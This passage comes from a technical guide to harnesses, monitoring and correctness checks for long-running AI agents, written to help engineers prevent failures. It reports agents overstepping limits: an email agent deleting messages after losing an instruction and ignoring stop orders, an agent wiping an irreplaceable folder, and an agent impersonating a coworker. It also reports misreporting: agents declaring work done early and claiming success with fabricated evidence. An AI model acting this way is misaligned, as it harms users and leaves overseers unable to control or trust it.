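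None of the four alternatives in the study beat the default. When a smaller, cheaper model wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the paper tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. Each of these scores comes from at most six runs, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

Mittal's small models did worse with a shortened history, but they had no other way to retrieve what was cut. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the agents' work was on disk, so they could reread it after their history was summarized.

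### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that deliberately uses such files. Anthropic's engineers had asked Claude Opus 4.5, running with automatic compaction, to build a copy of the company's chat website from a one-line request. The agent tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written code without notes and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in the project, the agent would start a session, see that several features worked, and declare the job done.

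To solve this, the engineers give the first session a different prompt from all the others. This session prepares the project rather than building features. It writes a script that starts the application, a progress file for notes, and a list of everything the finished website should do. It also makes the first entry in git, a program that records successive versions of the code.

For the chat website, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, the steps for testing the feature and a "passes" field that starts as false. A session can't easily mistake a partly built website for a finished one if 150 entries are still marked false. The prompt allows later sessions to change only the "passes" field and forbids them in strong terms to remove or edit tests. The engineers chose JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to rewrite it improperly than ordinary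 formatted text.

Every later session follows the same routine:

1. Check which folder it is working in.
2. Read the progress file and the recent git history.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
4. Start the application and test its basic functions, in this case by opening a chat, sending a message and waiting for a reply.
5. Repair anything that is broken, then build the chosen feature.
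6. Test the feature in a browser as a user would, and only then set "passes" to true.
7. Save the code in git with a descriptive message and update the progress file.

An agent that works on one feature at a time is less likely to run out of context in the middle of something large. The test at the start catches damage from the previous session before new code hides it, and the git history lets the agent go back to a version that worked. With the start-up script, the agent doesn't have to work out how to run the application in each session.

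The browser test was added because the model often marked features as complete after checking only parts of the code. Even with the test, the model missed some faults because its browser tool couldn't show it certain pop-up windows. The session that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, a weakness that separate evaluators address.

Anthropic gives no success rates for this harness, which its engineers designed for web applications. Research or negotiation will be harder to divide into small testable features, because nobody can list 200 checks on the first day. The rule about the feature list is only an instruction, but a stricter harness could compare the list before and after each session and reject any change outside the "passes" field.

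### A workaround that the next model didn't need

A context reset starts a new session with an empty context window. Resets also helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Engineers at Anthropic called this tendency "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, so they made resets an essential part of the harness. Each reset used extra tokens and time, and the next session depended entirely on the notes it received.

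Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished too early when the engineers ran it in the same harness, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight". A later harness ran each agent as one continuous session with ordinary compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages, and the model worked on a music program for more than two hours without that division. The engineers kept the agent that expanded a short request into a full specification, because the model built a less complete product without it.

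An operator therefore has to retest workarounds with each new model. When engineers at Anthropic first tried to simplify the harness, they removed too much at once. Results got worse, and they couldn't tell which missing part was responsible. They then removed one part at a time.

In 2026 Anthropic went further and removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newest models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Coding evaluations mainly measure whether the work gets done, so before removing a part that keeps rules in the context, an operator should also test whether the agent still follows those rules after the context has been summarized several times.

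### The files behind OpenAI's 25-hour run

OpenAI's 25-hour coding run also relied on files, but in one uninterrupted run. According to OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an employee gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty project and asked it to build a design tool. The agent used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The token total is more than 30 times the model's 400,000-token window, though it may count some text more than once. Four files held what the agent needed to know:

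| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Prompt.md | Goals, things to leave out, hard constraints, deliverables and the checks that define "done" |
| Plan.md | Small milestones, each with acceptance criteria and test commands, and notes on decisions |
| Implement.md | Working instructions: follow the plan, keep changes narrow, test after each milestone and repair failures before continuing |
| Documentation.md | Current status, decisions with their reasons, instructions for running the program and known problems |

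The specification sets a fixed goal, while the status file changes throughout the run, so keeping them separate means that an agent has no reason to edit the specification when it updates its status. The notes on decisions keep the agent from switching back and forth between two designs because it has lost its reasons for choosing one. They also let someone returning after several hours find out what happened.

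The employee considers these files the most important technique in the run. That may be right, but this was a single experiment with no comparison run without the files, and the result wasn't ready for production. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the same model lost the most from frequent summaries, but its score stayed about the same on the program-building tasks, where nearly all of its state was in files.

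But files can become too long to be useful. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that OpenAI built entirely with agents, some of which worked on a single task for more than six hours. The team first put all its guidance into one large file. The file took up space in the context window that the task needed, and it filled with outdated rules that the agents couldn't tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and automatic checks now look for outdated content and broken links.

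### Keeping the record outside the harness

Progress files contain only what an agent chose to write down, so the harness has to record the full session and store that record where it will survive if the harness fails. The first version of Anthropic's hosted agent service kept the record, the harness and the agent's working files in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost.

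The 2026 design in *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened. The harness runs the agent loop and writes each event to the log. The agent runs code and edits files in the sandbox, which the harness calls like any other tool.

If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can ask for a new sandbox. The new one starts from a standard recipe, so any files the agent hadn't saved elsewhere are presumably lost. If the harness fails, another can read the log and continue from the last event, although resuming safely after a crash takes more than a log. An operator can also install a new version of the harness without changing the other two parts.

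The log also makes compaction less final. The harness can send the model a short summary and later fetch any stretch of the original events, which remain in storage. For example, it can retrieve the events just before an action to recover the reason for it.

Storage alone doesn't solve the problem, though. Salle and colleagues tested one method that saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This didn't raise scores, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper tasks from 0.38 to about 0.24. *MarkovSim* (2026) notes that external memory helps only if the agent retrieves the right item at the right time. An agent may discover that it has lost a fact when it needs that fact, but it has no reason to search for a lost prohibition because it can carry on without it.

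### When a summary loses an instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) quotes. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which she says the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails. She sent three orders to stop from her phone within about two minutes, but the agent continued, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

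The explanation is Yue's own, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as her report. It covers only part of what happened, because the agent's loss of the first instruction can't explain why it ignored the orders to stop that came afterward.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the first part in an experiment. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a similar request and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had omitted the instruction (37%).

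In the terms introduced earlier, the missing instruction is an error and the unapproved deletion is the failure. Between the two, the agent works normally and its summary looks sensible. An operator should treat a lost instruction as a safety fault in the harness, even if no harm has followed, because the agent's next action may be irreversible.

Summaries also lose prohibitions more often than goals. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. This is probably because a model can continue without the limits but not without the goal. The researchers asked for constraints in their summary prompt, but models in their experiments still dropped them.

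More rules are lost as summaries are repeated. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, an average of 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. If each summary had an independent 31% chance of losing each remaining rule, only about 3% of the rules would be left after ten summaries, but 36% were. Differences between models probably explain some of this gap, since Opus 4.6's summaries were missing an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's were missing 2.73. The missing rules didn't cause the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first summary.

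Estimates of the overall share of instructions that survive vary widely. Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in the real sessions, while Wang and colleagues found an average of 17% in tests with mostly smaller models and instructions that they inserted into long conversations. An operator can't assume either rate applies to another harness.

An operator can control where the instruction is stored. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) placed the same company rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, in different parts of the context. Compaction caused no additional violations when a rule was in the system message, the standing text that many harnesses keep unchanged. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user during the conversation, and by 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory. Chen's summaries were very short, and the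 effect would be smaller with longer ones. In a separate test, the rule survived in 88% of summaries of up to 300 words and in 23% of those limited to 15 words.

OpenClaw has a similar division. According to a guide by VelvetShark, OpenClaw loads certain rule files from disk at the start of every session, while the conversation, which contained Yue's instruction, can be summarised. OpenClaw's documentation also describes an extra turn before compaction in which the agent can save notes to disk, but this again depends on the model choosing the right things to save.

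A more reliable method is to store instructions separately from the summary and have the harness add them back, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and used about 47 tokens. For instructions that users give during the task, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting constraint into a register, which kept more than 90% of them.

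Even then, the agent can break a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Yue's agent needed read access to email to make suggestions, but it didn't need delete access until she had approved the list.

### What a state file has to keep

For the agent that repairs nightly tests, the operator puts the written terms from the earlier table into one file, which the agent's user account can't change. The agent keeps its state in a second file, which could look like this after three hours:

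```json
{
  "last_good_version": "8f31c2a",
  "failing": ["invoice_rounding", "fax_export"],
  "tried": {"invoice_rounding": ["round each line: totals differ",
                                 "round the total: tax is wrong"]},
  "needs_approval": ["remove fax_export test (feature dropped)"],
  "next": "compare the tax rules in billing/tax.py"
}
```

The harness adds the terms to the context after every compaction or reset. It can then check that they are there by comparing the text, without a model.

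The harness should never leave the following to a summary:

- the goal and the conditions for stopping
- every prohibition and every limit on what the agent may touch
- approvals that the agent is still waiting for, and those that someone refused or withdrew
- actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and sent emails, with their exact reference numbers
- failed attempts and the reasons they failed

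If a summary shortens "remove fax_export test, needs approval" to "remove fax_export test", it changes a question into an instruction. If it omits the list of failed attempts, the agent may retry the same two fixes after each compaction and never reach the limit of five different fixes.

The agent also has to remove an instruction from the list when someone withdraws it. If Yue had approved the deletions, a list that only adds entries would have kept the old instruction to wait alongside the new permission. Each entry therefore needs a date and the name of the person who gave the instruction, and only that person or the operator should be able to cancel it. The agent can safely summarize or drop most of the rest of its context, such as old test output and the text of files it can open again.

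## Checking that the system is alive and making progress

The test-fixing agent's state file shows its progress as of the last time it wrote to the file. If the latest entry is 40 minutes old, the agent may be waiting for a long build, the harness may have crashed, or the model may be repeating a command that fails every time. The file looks the same in all these cases, so an unattended run needs other checks to tell them apart.

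### What each check proves

The table lists four kinds of health check, starting with the one that proves least.

| Check | What it proves | How to check an agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | The process exists | Look for the harness in the operating system's list of processes | A harness that waits forever for a reply |
| Readiness | The system can accept work | Make a tiny model call, run a harmless command, check the free disk space | An agent that could work but doesn't |
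| Heartbeat | Some part of the system still sends signals on time | Have the harness report to an outside program every minute | A fault in any part that doesn't send the signal |
| Progress | The work advances | Look for a new saved version of the code, a newly passing test or a newly recorded failed fix | Work that advances in the wrong direction |

If the process has died, the operator's software can restart it. If the process is running but can't accept work, restarting it often doesn't help, because a restart won't bring back a model provider that is down. The harness should wait and try again later. Frequent readiness checks are cheap. A 200-token model call every minute uses 288,000 tokens a day, which costs about 29 cents at $1 per million tokens.

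OpenClaw uses the word "heartbeat" for something different, as *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains. Every 30 minutes, OpenClaw starts a turn in which the agent goes through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent gives a fixed "OK" reply, which OpenClaw hides, so the owner sees nothing whether the agent is healthy or dead. In the study, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents with email and chat access fail. The silence mattered because scheduled tasks often failed to start and a person had to notice. To get a heartbeat in the usual sense, an operator could send each "OK" to an outside program that raises an alarm when one is overdue.

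### The watchdog and its timing

A watchdog is a program that acts when an expected signal stops, for example by restarting the harness or calling an engineer. It has to run outside whatever it watches. A watchdog inside the harness process stops when that process does, and one on the same machine stops when the machine does. If the watchdog runs under the agent's user account, the agent can stop it or change its settings. The agents in the OpenClaw study could edit every file in their workspace, including their own heartbeat checklist, and one agent changed that checklist at the request of someone who wasn't the agent's owner. The watchdog can fail too, so it should send its own signal to a second service.

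Suppose the harness sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds and the watchdog allows three misses, then acts on the fourth. If the harness crashes just after a heartbeat, the fourth miss comes four minutes later. If it crashes just before a heartbeat is due, the fourth miss comes three minutes later. With an interval T and m allowed misses, the detection delay is between m × T and (m + 1) × T.

These settings would kill a healthy agent during a 40-minute build. A simple harness sends a heartbeat once per turn of the agent loop, and no turns occur while the build runs. After about four minutes the watchdog restarts the harness, the agent starts the build again, and the cycle repeats. This could happen 120 times in eight hours without the build ever finishing.

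Allowing 45 missed heartbeats would let the build finish, but a real crash could then go unnoticed for 46 minutes. The harness could also send the heartbeat from a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. The heartbeat would then continue during the build, but also if the agent loop got stuck.

It is better for the tool runner, the part of the harness that carries out commands, to send its own signal while a command is running. The watchdog can then apply the four-minute rule to whichever part is active. A hung build is still a running process, so the command also needs a time limit. For this build, the 20-minute limit in the earlier table would have to rise to perhaps 60 minutes. The Argus Team's system also tracks long external jobs separately from the model's reasoning.

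A long model call can also look like a crash. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at its high effort setting that Claude Code's screen seemed frozen. Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium in March, then reversed the change five weeks later because users preferred better answers to faster ones. If the provider streams the model's output, the harness can treat each new piece as evidence that the call is still running and let the model finish.

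### Gray failure

A heartbeat that continues while the agent loop is stuck is a case of gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines the term using incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A system is in gray failure when at least one of its users observes a problem while the system's own monitor reports that it is healthy. No repair starts, because the repair mechanism depends on the monitor.

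In some of the Azure incidents, virtual machines lost their network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. Their heartbeats took a different route, through the host computer, so the program managing them detected no problem. Repairs began only after a customer reported the failure.

In another incident, a storage server was running short of capacity, but a bug hid this from the program that distributed the data. The program kept sending data until the server crashed and rebooted. The server then looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a monitor detected the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. This put more load on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. A restart restores the heartbeat even when it doesn't remove the cause, so a watchdog should also count restarts and call a person after, say, three in an hour.

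Huang and colleagues recommend replacing a single heartbeat with several kinds of measurement, including tests that imitate what users do. They warn that too many tests can overload a system that is already struggling. They also suggest collecting observations from many components and combining them outside the core system. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that can turn any component into an observer.

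For an agent, the gateway can serve as an outside observer because it records every model call. An operator can compare its record with the heartbeat and the tool runner's signal:

| Heartbeat | Recent model calls | Command running | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Working, or repeating itself |
| Yes | No | Yes | Waiting for a long command |
| Yes | No | No | The agent loop is stuck |
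| No | No | No | The harness is dead |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | A leftover program is still using the key |

The last row is the pattern that dev112's leftover scripts would have produced if they had gone through a gateway.

### Loops and stalls

An agent can send heartbeats and make model calls while it reads the same file for the hundredth time. Many harnesses therefore search the trajectory for repetition. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default and can stop the run when it finds one of these patterns since the last user message:

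- the same action gives the same result four times
- the same action leads to an error three times
- the agent sends three messages in a row without making progress
- two different pairs of action and result alternate six times
- errors about a full context window keep recurring.

Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes stricter settings for another open-source harness. Three identical calls in a row trigger its detector, and so do two calls that alternate just twice. Every such rule gives some false alarms and misses some loops:

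| Rule | Example of a false alarm | Example of a missed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | The agent checks whether a long build has finished | Each result contains a new time or number |
| Same action, repeated error | The agent waits for a service to come back | The agent makes a slightly different wrong call each time |
| Two alternating calls | The agent monitors two servers in turn | Three calls repeat in a cycle |
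| Several messages without action | The agent delivers a long report in parts | The agent makes a pointless tool call between messages |
| No changed file or decision for 45 minutes | The agent reads a large unfamiliar program | The agent changes one line back and forth |

An agent that checks its 40-minute build every five minutes gets the answer "still running" for the fourth time after 20 minutes, and OpenHands' first rule then treats it as stuck. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection* describes a framework with a separate rule for repeated checks that bring no new result, and advises raising the threshold or turning off the rule for agents that have to monitor something. Giving the agent a tool that waits for the build and returns only when it ends would also avoid the false alarm. The strict rule about alternating calls could also stop an agent that rereads files after compaction, which it often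 has good reason to do.

The way a detector compares calls determines which loops it misses. OpenHands ignores the timestamps that the harness adds to its records but compares the full text of each result, so it may miss a loop that reruns a test program if the program prints how long it took. OpenHands also compares the reasoning that accompanies an action, so a model can repeat a command without triggering the rule if it words its reasoning differently.

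OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, counts a repetition only if the model received the result and then made the same call again. Five identical calls sent together therefore count as one. Changing the call's inputs resets the count, but calling other tools in between doesn't. OpenRouter also warns that if a harness blocks a repeated call but doesn't stop the run, the model can retry the blocked call forever. The operator can exempt a tool whose repeated calls are harmless, or have the harness switch to a stronger model for one turn to get the agent unstuck.

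Stopping an unattended run by mistake can do more harm than allowing a few extra repetitions, because a false alarm at 11 p.m. can waste the whole night. The calls made by the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill cost about $3.33 each. If they were identical, a detector that stopped the run at the fourth call would have limited the loss to about $13, and one that stopped it at the twentieth, to about $67. It therefore makes sense to warn the model after four repetitions and stop the run only after about 20. Calls that could do damage when repeated, such as payments, need a much lower threshold.

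A rule about progress can catch loops that never repeat exactly. For the test-fixing agent, the harness could warn after 45 minutes without a new saved version, a newly passing test or a newly recorded failed fix, excluding time spent waiting for a command. A failed fix counts as progress because it rules something out. The Argus Team likewise treats a test that rules out an approach as productive, and its system stops or reformulates work that repeatedly changes no decision or file. If the agent returns to the same failed idea after making a new plan, only a check of the work itself will reveal the loop.

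### Why an existing limit may not stop a loop

Loop detectors look for repetition during a run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for the causes of repetition in an agent's source code, without running it. The program searches for paths that can repeatedly return to a model call or another costly step, then checks whether any limit applies to the whole path. The researchers used it on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. It found 340 possible cases, and a language model narrowed them down to 74. By reading the code, the researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects.

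That is 0.7% of the projects, and the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked the results of two simpler methods, they found seven cases their own program had missed. They also left out agents that repeat useless work in ways that only the content reveals. However, a confirmed case means the code permits an endless loop, and the study doesn't show how often one occurs in use.

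The largest groups were 17 cases of unlimited retries after an error, 16 of unlimited tool calls and 14 of conversations between agents with no limit on turns. One case comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a template. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The program has no limit on retries, and the conversation grows each time. If a fault at the provider made every answer empty, the program could continue until the conversation no longer fit in the context window.

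Popular frameworks can limit turns, and some do so by default, but a limit may count something other than what repeats. Hou and colleagues point out that a limit on an inner agent doesn't restrict an outer loop that keeps starting it. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and a reviewing agent returns drafts until it approves one. If each draft takes ten minutes, the writing agent can take up to 480 turns in eight hours without exceeding its limit.

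A limit can also fail to stop repetition when a tool retries a request internally, because all the retries count as one turn of the agent loop. A counter held in the harness's memory resets to zero when the harness restarts. The operator should therefore set a limit on the outermost loop, store its counter outside the harness, and keep the gateway's spending limit as a backstop.

### The "nine-day" conversation and endless background jobs

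Shapira and colleagues tried to create such a loop between two agents, Ash and Flux, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5. A researcher told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The original February 2026 paper reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The current online version of *Agents of Chaos* corrects this and reports that the exchange lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The original figures of 60,000 tokens over nine days were already odd, because they work out to fewer than five tokens a minute. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* lists further proposed corrections, based on a comparison of the paper with the logs.

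Both versions also describe an earlier, accidental exchange that gave the researchers the idea for the experiment. Two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages and making them write more. A display showing who had sent each message could have prevented the false alarm.

The background jobs in the study are a more serious problem for unattended runs. In one test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no more changes and stopped. In the next test, the researcher asked it to write the time of its latest check into a file and check whether that time became outdated. Ash started two background scripts, one for each task, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had an end condition.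 When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said this would waste resources and create processes that were hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running. Flux also created a scheduled job that would check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

The request that Ash handled well included an end condition and the other didn't, but one attempt at each is too few to establish the cause. Rules that look for repeated tool calls can't detect such scripts, because the agent makes only one call to start a script, which then runs on its own. Ash's script was also useless as a health check, because it would keep updating the time in the file even if the agent had stopped working.

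Every background job needs an expiry time. A job that the system's scheduler starts usually runs outside the run's control group, so the group's time limit doesn't stop it. The operator should list scheduled jobs before and after the run and remove any that the written terms don't call for.

### When the model service gets worse

An agent can also pass all these checks while the provider's service returns worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the software and servers that run the company's models made answers worse in August and early September 2025.

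From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a longer context window. The share was 0.8% at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load, it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the request before them, so most runs would have had no misrouted calls, while a few would have had many. If the fault had affected requests at random, a run of 500 calls in early August would have had about four. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

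Two other faults appeared in late August. One made models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. The other could remove the most likely next token from the model's choices. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic's notice that Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours, long enough to cover an entire two-day run.

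Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints led to an investigation in late August, and Anthropic made the first repair to the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

The faults in Anthropic's April 2026 report were in Claude Code and related products, so programs that called the API directly were unaffected. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change intended to save money when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model continued to work but became forgetful and repetitive. The same bug would affect an agent that waits overnight for an approval.

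Code reviews and automatic tests missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster, because the company could no longer reuse work from earlier requests. A sudden rise in the cost per turn can therefore signal a quality problem. A separate instruction to write more briefly passed several weeks of tests in April, but broader tests then showed a 3% drop in performance.

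An operator who kept the same harness version throughout a run would probably have avoided the faults that appeared in spring 2026. Choosing a fixed model version wouldn't have helped in 2025, because those faults were in the provider's systems. Operators can check for such problems by running a fixed set of test tasks with known answers before the start and every few hours afterwards. These tasks should use the same harness, account and model settings as the real work.

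Suppose an operator has 20 such tasks, and the model normally has a 90% chance of passing each. An alarm at 14 or fewer passes would go off by chance in about 1% of rounds. If the pass rate fell to 60%, a single round would detect it 87% of the time. If the operator acts only after two bad rounds in a row, false alarms become very rare. Small declines are much harder to detect, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator would need about 670 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 87%.

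Fixed tasks can also miss a fault that affects few requests. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, 20 independent test calls would have had only a 15% chance of including any of them. The tests might also reach a healthy server while the run stays on a faulty one. The harness should therefore monitor the run's own output for invalid tool calls, unexpected characters and an unusual number of retries or tokens per turn, compared with earlier successful runs.

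The harness should also record the time, model and harness version for every change the agent makes. If a provider announces a fault weeks later, the operator can then find the work from the affected period and recheck it.

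## Checking that the work is still correct

All the health checks described so far can pass while the work is wrong. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, the agent's command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing an error, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first sign of a problem came at step 23, when git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

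Meanwhile, the harness was running, the model was responding and new files kept appearing, so even a progress check would have found nothing wrong. Printing the current folder would have revealed the mistake at step 3, but nothing prompted the agent to do so.

### Errors enter early and show late

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models from 2025 in three harnesses. A model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final labels. In half of the runs, the decisive error had happened by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and visible signs of failure typically appeared around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of runs, was an unchecked assumption about the task or environment.

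Agents often don't notice their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The agent never noticed that mistake in 38.5% of the runs, and when nothing visibly broke, it noticed in only about one run in seven. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so an operator who reads only the end of the log will usually see nothing wrong.

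*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested compaction) examines what could have stopped such errors. It analyzes 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, which worked mostly on research questions. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form covering the earliest fault that led to the failure, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and which controls could have caught it.

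In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as results for a search the agent never made.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In another 60 (88%), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. In one of these 60 runs, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

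An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the assumption behind it, so a loop came back in a different form.

This last result is partly due to the choice of runs. The sample excluded successful runs, so it would have missed many cases in which an agent responded to an error and fixed it. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Among runs that received an error signal in time, agents responded to it in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Agents can therefore use evidence that their work is wrong, but operators can't rely on them to do so.

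The next table lists the main controls that Claude judged could both detect the error and act on the affected part of the system. Several could apply to the same run.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Check of the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stalls and stopping | 40% | 14 |
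| Source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

A task contract serves the same purpose as the written terms in an earlier section. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, and comparing that task with fixed terms could have exposed the mistake. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

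These percentages only suggest which controls are worth trying, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Claude judged each one with hindsight, and no person annotated a sample to measure agreement. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but that label marked the decisive mistake, which can come later than the first fault. The runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the largest group and 33 in the next, and all took place in sandboxes. Tests probably rank low because research questions seldom come with them.

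### Tests that the agent can't change

Tests can help agents recover from mistakes they initially miss. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message alerted them to the problem. On general command-line tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the researchers attribute most of the contrast to feedback from the environment.

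The harness should run the tests itself and record the results. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs, usually starting when the run could no longer succeed. For the test-fixing agent, the harness can copy the latest code to a clean machine, add the original test files from a folder the agent can't edit, and run all the tests there.

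Running the check on the clean machine also keeps it from damaging the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told to verify its work. It deleted a repository to prepare for another test, which also removed a script the task needed, and the run failed. The same model passed without the instruction.

A run can reach its goal and still do damage on the way, so testing the goal isn't enough. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long experiment, but the run still counted as solved. The harness should therefore test the invariants as well, for example by comparing each protected file's fingerprint with its fingerprint at the start of the run. This comparison only detects the loss, so protected files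 also need permissions that prevent deletion.

Nobody can write all the tests for open-ended work in advance. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes this point about long coding tasks, where the specification leaves most details open. A test suite can check that a report contains every required section, but not that its argument follows from its evidence.

### Reading the environment again before acting

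An agent acts on information about files, accounts and messages that can be hours old or wrong from the start. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Before the agent started to wait, the harness could have reopened the conversation and compared the recipient with the name in the task.

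A second reading has to use a different method from the first. If the accounting agent from the earlier example rereads its 1,200-line ledger with the faulty tool, it gets the same 1,000 lines and the same wrong total. Counting the lines with a separate program would expose the fault, as would comparing the total with the bank's closing balance.

The state can also change between the check and the action. If tests pass on version 41 of the code and the agent then edits one more file, the results may not hold for version 42. The harness should store the version number with the test result and release only that version. For an email, it can check the recipient, attachments and figures immediately before sending.

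Rereading everything before every step would be slow, so it makes sense to focus on actions that can't be undone and on facts that many later steps depend on, such as the current folder.

### A source for every stored fact

Once an agent has written a guess into its notes, later sessions will probably treat it as a fact. A summary can make this worse by turning "not checked" into "verified". The harness can require a source for each entry and reject entries without one. For the accounting agent, an entry could look like this:

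```json
{
  "fact": "June payments total $48,210",
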